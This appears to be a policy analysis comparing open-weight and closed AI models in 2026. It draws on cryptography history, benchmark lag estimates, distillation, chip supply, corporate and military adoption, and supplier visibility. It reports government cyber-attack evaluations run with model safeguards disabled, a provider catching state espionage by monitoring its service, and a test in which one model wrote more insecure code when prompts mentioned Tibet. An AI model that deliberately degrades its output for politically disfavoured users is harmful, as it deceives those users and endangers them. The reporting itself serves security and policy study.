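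Suppose two people publicly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, and sends 5, the remainder after dividing by 11. The first person then raises 5 to the power of 3, getting 125, and the second raises 8 to the power of 4, getting 4,096. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so 4 is their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen only 2, 11, 8 and 5. Finding the secret picks is easy with numbers this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method can do it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

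A method that can be described in a paragraph is very hard to contain. In 1977 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, three researchers at MIT, devised a related system that could also sign messages, and offered to mail their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. An NSA employee warned the engineers' professional association that publishing such work might break arms-export law. In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said publicly that uncontrolled research outside government posed clear risks to national security. He secured an arrangement for researchers to submit papers for review voluntarily, but the field kept growing.

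In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. It quickly spread abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, because the export rules covered software but not books. In 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every key, but hardly anyone bought it. By 2000 the United States had removed most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

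While export controls lasted, they delayed ordinary users more than determined ones, as Commey's model predicts. American companies sold foreign customers browsers with deliberately weak encryption through much of the 1990s, while anyone with a little technical skill could download PGP.

### What officials predicted and what happened

FBI Director Louis Freeh told Congress in 1997 that encryption without government access to keys would devastate the fight against crime and terrorism. A National Research Council committee had judged the year before that wider use of encryption would hamper some investigations but do more good than harm, partly because it protects businesses and infrastructure from attack.

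Early evidence favoured the committee. American courts began publishing figures on encryption in criminal wiretaps at the start of the 2000s, but the first cases they reported in which encryption kept investigators from reading messages were four in 2012. The figures leave out intelligence work and cases in which investigators never sought a wiretap because they expected encryption to defeat it. The difficulty grew once phones encrypted their contents by default. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had greatly overcounted. Officials correctly predicted that encryption would obstruct some investigations, but they overestimated how soon and how badly it would damage law enforcement as a whole.

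Open-weight AI may not turn out as well as encryption did. Encryption mainly protects information, and although it can help a criminal hide, it doesn't give him a new way to break into a bank. A capable AI model can help its user attack as well as defend. Public scrutiny also improves encryption, because a well-designed cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Outsiders can find flaws in a published AI model too, but its developer cannot fix every copy.

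### What the intelligence agencies did next

Three GCHQ employees discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974, before Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group. GCHQ made little use of the ideas, and open research erased its lead within a few years. But GCHQ did not become more open as a result. It kept the discovery secret until 1997, two decades after the ideas had become public.

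Another secret lead lasted much longer. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, but kept it secret at the NSA's request. Public researchers described it only around 1990, so a large, active open field went well over a decade without discovering something the NSA knew. Someone comparing only published work would have badly underestimated the agency, much as someone comparing released AI models may underestimate a secret one.

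Governments came to rely on publicly developed cryptography to protect their own information. In 1997 the United States opened an international competition for a new standard cipher, which a Belgian design won. In 2003 the NSA approved it for protecting classified information. For this purpose, a secret cipher no longer offered enough advantage to rule out using a published one.

Intelligence agencies changed how they spied. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described an NSA programme, costing about $250 million a year, that worked to weaken commercial encryption products, among other things. Suspicion fell on a random-number generator that the US standards agency had approved in 2006. Researchers had shown in 2007 that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a hidden key for predicting its output, and the standards agency withdrew it in 2014. In 1970, the CIA and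 West German intelligence had also secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to more than a hundred governments. The CIA kept its stake until 2018.

The agencies accepted that the mathematics was public and hid their work in the products, suppliers and computers around it. A state that downloads an open AI model and adds classified data and tools would do much the same. There is also little evidence that shared cryptography made rival powers more cooperative. American, Russian and Chinese specialists read the same papers, but Russia and China maintain their own encryption standards, partly because they distrust foreign ones.

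Open cryptography also had the advantage that no government or company could end the supply of world-class ciphers by withdrawing its support, because a few academics on modest salaries could produce them. Training a leading AI model costs far too much for a small academic group, so new open models will keep appearing near the frontier only while some company or government is willing to pay for them and give them away.

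## Whether open models keep pace with closed ones

For most of 2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to eight months earlier. This broadly supports the first step in the case for openness, that open models keep pace with closed ones. It is weaker evidence for the second step, that a secret lead will be small and short, because outsiders cannot test the models a secret programme would use.

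### How researchers calculate the lag

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That is above the 150.0 of OpenAI's closed GPT-5, released in August 2025, and below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The open model was therefore five months behind if measured from Gemini 3 Pro's release, or more than eight months behind if measured from GPT-5's.

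The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Epoch averages it over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which no model was significantly better. To allow for measurement error, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright.

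The lower figure rather understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

All these figures measure how long ago closed models passed a certain level, not how long open models will need to reach the level of today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the difference using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

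### Why the estimates differ

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. A data analyst who knows little about security could do the easiest, while the hardest need an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The upper end comes mainly from simulated computer networks that a model must attack without help. One, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.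 GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. If the second explanation is right, open models may trail by more on any long task, including those unrelated to hacking.

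The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has generally found that open models lag further behind closed ones overall than in cyber alone. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as a closed model six months older.

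| Open model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index, as used by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
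| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall | American frontier | About 8 months |

The choice of test therefore doubles GLM-5.2's measured lag. On a test of another subject, visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open models trailed closed ones by about seven months in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

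The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. Questions posted online can end up in a model's training data, so that it recalls answers instead of working them out. Developers can also tune their models towards well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on eight whose questions were private. Epoch likewise warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests. An intelligence agency's work is more like a private test, so the longer lag is probably closer to what a government would notice.

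These estimates also apply only to users who can run the best open model. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within about a year, so a small criminal group limited to such hardware could be further behind than a government ministry.

### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3, the model whose release prompted the industry letter of July 2026, was a clear advance on earlier open models but still far behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious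 kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes turned off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so the results compare the models' capabilities, including some that ordinary customers can't get from the closed ones.

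Open models then improved quickly. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and said it scored 54.4% on the same browser test, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), which compared GLM-5.3's skill at building complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had an interest in showing that its early warning was justified.

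An independent estimate gives a similar date. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If those months are counted back from October, those closed models date from March or April, and GLM-5.3 was about four to five months behind when it was released in August.

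Moonshot followed in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of other leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all scored 53. Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier on this index before. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports 65.7% on a test of practical computer tasks, against 66.4% for Opus 5.5. But Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not yet published the weights at launch, so nobody outside the company could use them to check its figures.

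In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June, so the open model was about four months behind when customers first got access to it and about five when its weights came out. AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July, when it had warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump in cyber skills that closed models made in the spring.

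The near-tie on the general index did not last. Five days after Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, nine points above the earlier Google model that K3.1 Pro had narrowly beaten. At the time, Google offered Carbon only to selected users. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November. The best closed models had scored about 159 in the spring.

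Open models from outside China have been weaker than Chinese ones. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October. Large 4 has a trillion weights, about a third as many as Kimi K3, though size is a poor guide to performance. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped publishing their weights, open models would probably fall further behind closed ones immediately.

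### What a few months are worth

A lag of six months mattered less when AI was improving slowly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. If open models follow the same path L months later, closed models can do tasks longer by a factor of

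2^(L/3.6).

If open models lag the best public models by four months, the tasks they can complete are shorter by a factor of about 2.2. For a seven-month lag, the factor is about 3.8. The best public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so an open model would complete tasks of up to about 12.5 hours with a four-month lag and 7 hours with a seven-month lag.

This is only an illustration, since AISI's lag is for cyberattacks while METR's doubling time is mainly for software work. Open models may not follow the closed models' curve, and progress often comes in jumps. Usefulness also isn't proportional to the length of task a model can do. A model limited to tasks half as long may do almost everything a translator needs and still fail at every step of an attack where one particular skill is needed.

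The calculation does show how the gap in capability can grow while the lag in months stays the same. If task length doubled every seven months instead, the same lags would give factors of only 1.5 and 2. AI has been improving faster while the lag has changed fairly little, so a six-month lead in 2026 probably gives a government a larger advantage than it would have a few years ago. This weakens the argument that a short lead is not worth having.

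Open models' lower prices partly make up for their weaker performance. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could make about 70 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. The extra attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not much if the model gets stuck in the same place every time.

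### What keeps open models close

Chinese developers have stayed close despite having far fewer chips. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, while GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even a sizeable error would not eliminate the difference. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, just below GPT-5's 150.0.

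Part of the explanation is algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same performance from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the operations needed would have fallen by a factor of only about 2.3 between GPT-5 and K2.5. Unless the estimates are badly wrong, Moonshot must have had another advantage, perhaps unusually good methods or help from other companies' models.

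Some of those methods come from published research. Z.ai and DeepSeek can build on the technical report and training software that came with K3. American companies can read the same papers, so publication gives open developers no advantage over closed ones, but it does limit the closed companies' lead to what they have not published.

Developers can also improve a model a great deal without training a new one from scratch. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves an already trained model, for instance by rewarding it for completing tasks. GLM-5.3 has the same design as GLM-5.2 but more post-training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026). Each upgrade took about two or three months.

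### The dispute over distillation

American officials emphasise distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026).

There is less agreement on how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that, according to one unnamed US official, Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the official's account supports tighter controls on China and the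 other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

Evidence about particular models is limited. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) treats this as unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

The White House claimed in an April 2026 memorandum that models built by unauthorised distillation look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance. The longer lag on private tests is consistent with that claim, but ordinary tuning towards public tests would also produce it. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that the claim no longer consistently holds, and gives the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. The Decoder suggests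 that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at writing attack code. This is plausible, because the American models on general sale refuse many such requests and so provide few examples to copy.

What keeps open models close to closed ones matters for the argument about secrecy, because a company can distil only a model it can query. If distillation is the main reason, open models will stay close to what American companies sell but could fall well behind what those companies or the US government keep private. If shared research and Chinese engineering matter more, rivals could match a hidden model more easily, since they would not need access to it.

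### Chips and the decision to publish

China's shortage of chips is the most obvious threat to open models keeping pace. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work, though China has plenty of electricity.

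The shortage of computing power has not yet opened a large gap in the performance of released models. It could if progress depends more on heavy post-training, which used much more of it in K3.1 Pro than in K3, or on running many experiments at once. New computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, so even if China's share stays the same, the absolute difference in capacity will grow quickly.

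Chinese chips may relieve some of the pressure. DeepSeek says Huawei's newest chips already handle substantial customer traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Serving customers is easier than training a leading model, but doing it on Huawei chips could free Nvidia chips for training.

Open models could also fall behind because developers choose to wait longer before releasing weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and published the weights about two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai waited about as long to publish the weights of GLM-5.3. Either company could extend the delay to six months without announcing that it had given up on openness.

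Developers can also deliberately weaken some of a model's skills before publishing it. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so the cut had limited effect on that kind of task. But if the practice spreads, open models could keep pace in general while falling behind in the skills that matter most to armies and intelligence agencies.

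### The lag behind unreleased models

Epoch warns that its figures may understate open models' true lag because leading companies do not always release their most capable models. Its data set lists, without a score, a mathematics system that Google DeepMind had announced but not released as of May 2026.

Outsiders know something about models that companies announce but restrict. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. Open models approached Mythos Preview within about five months and matched Mythos 5 on some tests in about four, so restricting these two models did not noticeably lengthen the lag. But they are a poor guide to a truly secret model, because rivals knew roughly what Mythos could do and that it was worth trying to match. Rivals could also query Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public. Mythos 5 is a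 version of that model without its cyber safeguards.

Open models' lag behind unannounced closed models is their lag behind released ones plus the time the developer has kept its model private. Adding Kokotajlo's 2025 guess of three to nine months for that private period to AISI's estimate of four to seven months for the public lag gives seven to sixteen months. At METR's doubling time, the hidden model could do tasks roughly 4 to 22 times as long as the best open model could. This sum combines a guess with an estimate of something different, and companies may now release models sooner after building them. Still, its low end of seven months equals the high end of the lag behind released models.

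Further training on classified data could extend a state's lead. But a government programme that cannot attract good researchers could easily trail the leading companies. Published test scores do not show whether a state is ahead or behind.

Some officials can see more than the public can. AISI and CAISI have tested American models with their safeguards off, and the US government can ask American companies about systems they have not released. The Chinese government can buy access to Claude Opus 5.5 through an intermediary and compare it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it has to rely on spies, leaks and guesswork to learn about unreleased American models.

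## Who uses open models, including armed forces

In its tenders, the Chinese military requests some of the same open-weight models that large American companies use. So rivals do share a technology, as the case for openness assumes. It is much harder to find out what they do with it, because a developer learns nothing about a copy running on someone else's computers. Most of the evidence comes from download counts, a congressional investigation and military tenders.

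### Downloads and derived models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had 942 million downloads.

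People also fine-tune or otherwise adapt the models they download, creating new models called derivatives. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Such totals depend on the definition. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name.

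| Measure | Chinese share or total | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of 1,500 language models | 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion, to March 2026 | Automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, and private copies go uncounted |
| Downloads of all models on Hugging Face | 41% in the year to March 2026 | Very small models make up most of the total |
| New derivatives of the 1,500 models | 70% in February 2026 | Misses derivatives whose makers do not name the parent |
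| Open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models | 72.7% in January 2026 | One marketplace, and only its ten most used open models each month |

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. A software team whose automated tests fetch a small model 50 times a day therefore adds 18,250 downloads a year, while an army that copies a large model once and runs it on thousands of machines adds one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, uses Hugging Face's internal records to remove duplicates. China still led the United States by 44.2% to 27.9% among popular new models, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, so repeated downloads do not explain the Chinese lead.

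Most downloads are of models too small to matter much to a great power. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 腾讯科技, reports that among models of known size, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for 1%. Even excluding many small specialised models, Lambert and Brand find that about three-quarters of downloads are of models with under 10 billion weights. By May 2026, Qwen's smallest third-generation model had 108 million downloads, while Moonshot's far more capable Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million.

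Politicians sometimes overstate these figures. A congressional letter quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models grew from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. The numbers closely match a 2025 study of OpenRouter traffic, in which Chinese open models rose from about 1% to nearly 30% in their best weeks but averaged about 13% over the year. If the estimate came from that study, it is wrong to call it global, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and their choices are a poor guide to what banks or ministries use.

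### Smaller states

A government without a leading AI company can train a modest model of its own or, more cheaply, adapt someone else's. In 2025, South Korea named five national champions, including LG and Naver, to build competitive domestic models. Hugging Face reports that three Korean models were trending on its site at once in February 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Singapore's national AI programme adapted existing models instead. It based earlier versions of its Southeast Asian language model on models from Meta and Google, then built a version on Qwen in late 2025.

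These projects make small states less dependent on hosted services and give them models that work better in their own languages. But the projects do not bring these states near the frontier of AI capability, and a country that adapts Qwen still relies on Alibaba for the next version.

### The House chairs' report

Over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face, but an account doesn't show which models a company runs or why. Congress obtained better evidence about three companies. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report by their Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar.

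Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so the developers' sales figures would not include this use.

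The third company, Anysphere, makes the coding tool Cursor. It built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

The chairs compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect models to be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, rename it and build it into another product. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that even the companies that signed July's industry letter defending open weights accepted that modified versions are difficult to trace. Researchers can identify a model's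 derivatives from the labels that makers attach. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 146 derivatives of one IBM model, but a maker can leave the label off.

The chairs also fear economic dependence. They write that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers withstand heavy losses, that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US government commission, describes a further benefit to China: wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. The chairs repeat the accusation that Chinese companies distilled American models on an industrial scale, and cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

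The chairs' last concern is how the models behave. Some researchers have found that Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive subject. In a 2025 test by the security company CrowdStrike, DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time when the prompt was neutral, and 27% when it described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's positions. The chairs add that published models give everyone powerful hacking tools.

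The report makes twelve recommendations. The chairs want a national initiative to build American open-weight models, since the best American one came tenth in the ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese models. They propose a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also call for systematic testing of Chinese models, more sharing of threat information, penalties for illicit distillation and joint work with allies. In Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the security expert Mark Montgomery agreed that companies would put lower costs ahead of security. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers’ request for information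 from DoorDash* (2026), quoted experts who called the inquiry into DoorDash politically driven.

The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. A downloaded model keeps working without its supplier, whereas a telephone network needs its supplier's updates. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, which is much easier than removing radio equipment. The chairs have a stronger case on tracing, because Cursor's customers did not know they were using a Chinese model. The three companies were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common any of this is, and the chairs themselves call the examples illustrative.

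### Military use

The best-known early case involved Llama, a model made by the American company Meta. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers had adapted an early version, with 13 billion weights, for military use. Some of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They trained the model further on 100,000 records of military dialogue, called the result ChatBIT, and hoped to use it to gather intelligence and support commanders' decisions. Meta prohibited military use in its terms but had no practical way to enforce them against the Chinese army. Meta said that one outdated model was irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI.

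The researchers added very little training data to Llama. Even if each of their 100,000 records contained 500 fragments of text, the total would be 50 million fragments, compared with at least a trillion in Llama's original training. Reuters found no proof that the army had used ChatBIT. Reuters could report on the project only because the researchers had described it in a public paper.

The Chinese army has since turned to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. A senior US official had earlier told Reuters that procurement records contained over 150 references to DeepSeek, but those records covered the wider defence industry as well as the army. The House committees found later examples. IANS reports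 that a July 2026 tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another military project wanted an offline system using the models of four Chinese companies.

A tender shows what an office wanted to buy, but not whether the supplier delivered it or soldiers found it useful. Armies are also unlikely to advertise their most secret projects, so public tenders probably overstate the share of routine work such as training and translation.

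American agencies use open models too. Days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Meta allowed US national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama, and Scale AI announced Defense Llama, a version trained further on material including military doctrine and the law of war. Lilt, a company that translates foreign intelligence for the US military, installs its software on government servers with no internet connection. *Wired* reported in 2025 that Lilt had used open models from Meta and Google on these servers because it could not install OpenAI's closed models there.

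EdgeRunner AI, another American military supplier, trained the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. In the company's 2025 tests of combat, medical and cyber knowledge, the new model matched or beat GPT-5 in most settings, though its base model is small enough to run on a good laptop. EdgeRunner wrote the tests and sells the model, so the results probably overstate how well it compares. Still, they suggest that a fairly small addition can make a big difference in specialised work, which is the assumption behind the objection about an open base with a secret addition.

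### What the supplier can see

Governments can also run closed models on isolated networks. Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on one for American intelligence agencies in 2024, and Anthropic has supplied Claude for classified work. The developer usually cannot see individual requests on such networks, but it still has a contract with a known customer.

| Arrangement | Does the developer know the user? | Can it read requests? | Can it restrict use? |
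|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | Usually, unless the user hides behind a false account | Usually | Yes, by blocking requests or closing the account |
| Closed model on an isolated government network | Yes | Usually not | Through the contract and by withholding updates |
| Downloaded weights | No | No | Only through a licence that it may be unable to enforce |

Companies that host AI models have exposed secret state activity. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that, by monitoring its own service, it had discovered a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for cyber-espionage. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, investigators would have had only the traces left on victims' networks.

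A contract can also make a dispute public. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. The public learned some of the restrictions the department did not want to accept. If the department had been using downloaded weights, it would have had no supplier to negotiate with.

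Publishing weights lets everyone learn more about the model but makes it easier to hide what people do with it, which is a serious problem for the claim that openness reduces secrecy. The effect on great-power rivalry is smaller than it first appears, because American companies do not show Beijing their records of US military use. When the US Army replaces a model hosted by an American company with an open one, Congress, the courts and the company's own staff lose more information than China, which never had those records except perhaps through spies.

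Running an open model gives a state a larger gain in privacy when it would otherwise rely on a foreign supplier. A Chinese military unit that uses a hosted American model risks exposing its interests to an American company, and perhaps to US intelligence. Llama removed that risk in 2024 because it could be run on the unit's own computers. A small country's security service gains the same privacy when it downloads Qwen instead of using a model hosted abroad.

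### What rivals can learn from a shared model

When a Chinese military tender names DeepSeek, American analysts can download the model, measure what it does well, look for inputs that make it fail, and train it further on public military texts to estimate what the army might have built. They can do this without DeepSeek noticing, which would be difficult with a hosted model. Some of the weaknesses they find should also appear in the military version.

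Testing an open base model shows something closer to the minimum a military system can do than a full picture of it. If EdgeRunner's results are right, anyone who tested only OpenAI's small base model would have badly underestimated the military version. The tests would also not show which databases and sensors are connected to the system, or whether an officer checks its answers before anyone acts on them.

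The US can learn more about Chinese military AI from the open models of 2026 than China can learn about American military AI. The Chinese army's known projects use models that Americans can download. The US government also has closed models, and Chinese analysts cannot examine the versions on its classified networks. A Chinese official might reasonably see this imbalance as a reason to publish less.

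### Why downloads are a poor measure of power

China leads in downloads of open models largely because of small models, and some of the heaviest users of its models are American, so the lead is not a strategic one. If Chessen and Martell are right that a country gains most by applying AI widely, Airbnb's use of Qwen, a Chinese model, helps the United States, at least as long as the country can keep getting good models.

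The usefulness of a downloaded model depends heavily on what its owner already has, including computing power and classified data such as submarine recordings. If the United States and China ran the same model on the same share of their chips, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. The extra copies would help a great deal in searching millions of lines of software for flaws, but very little in drafting a single war plan.

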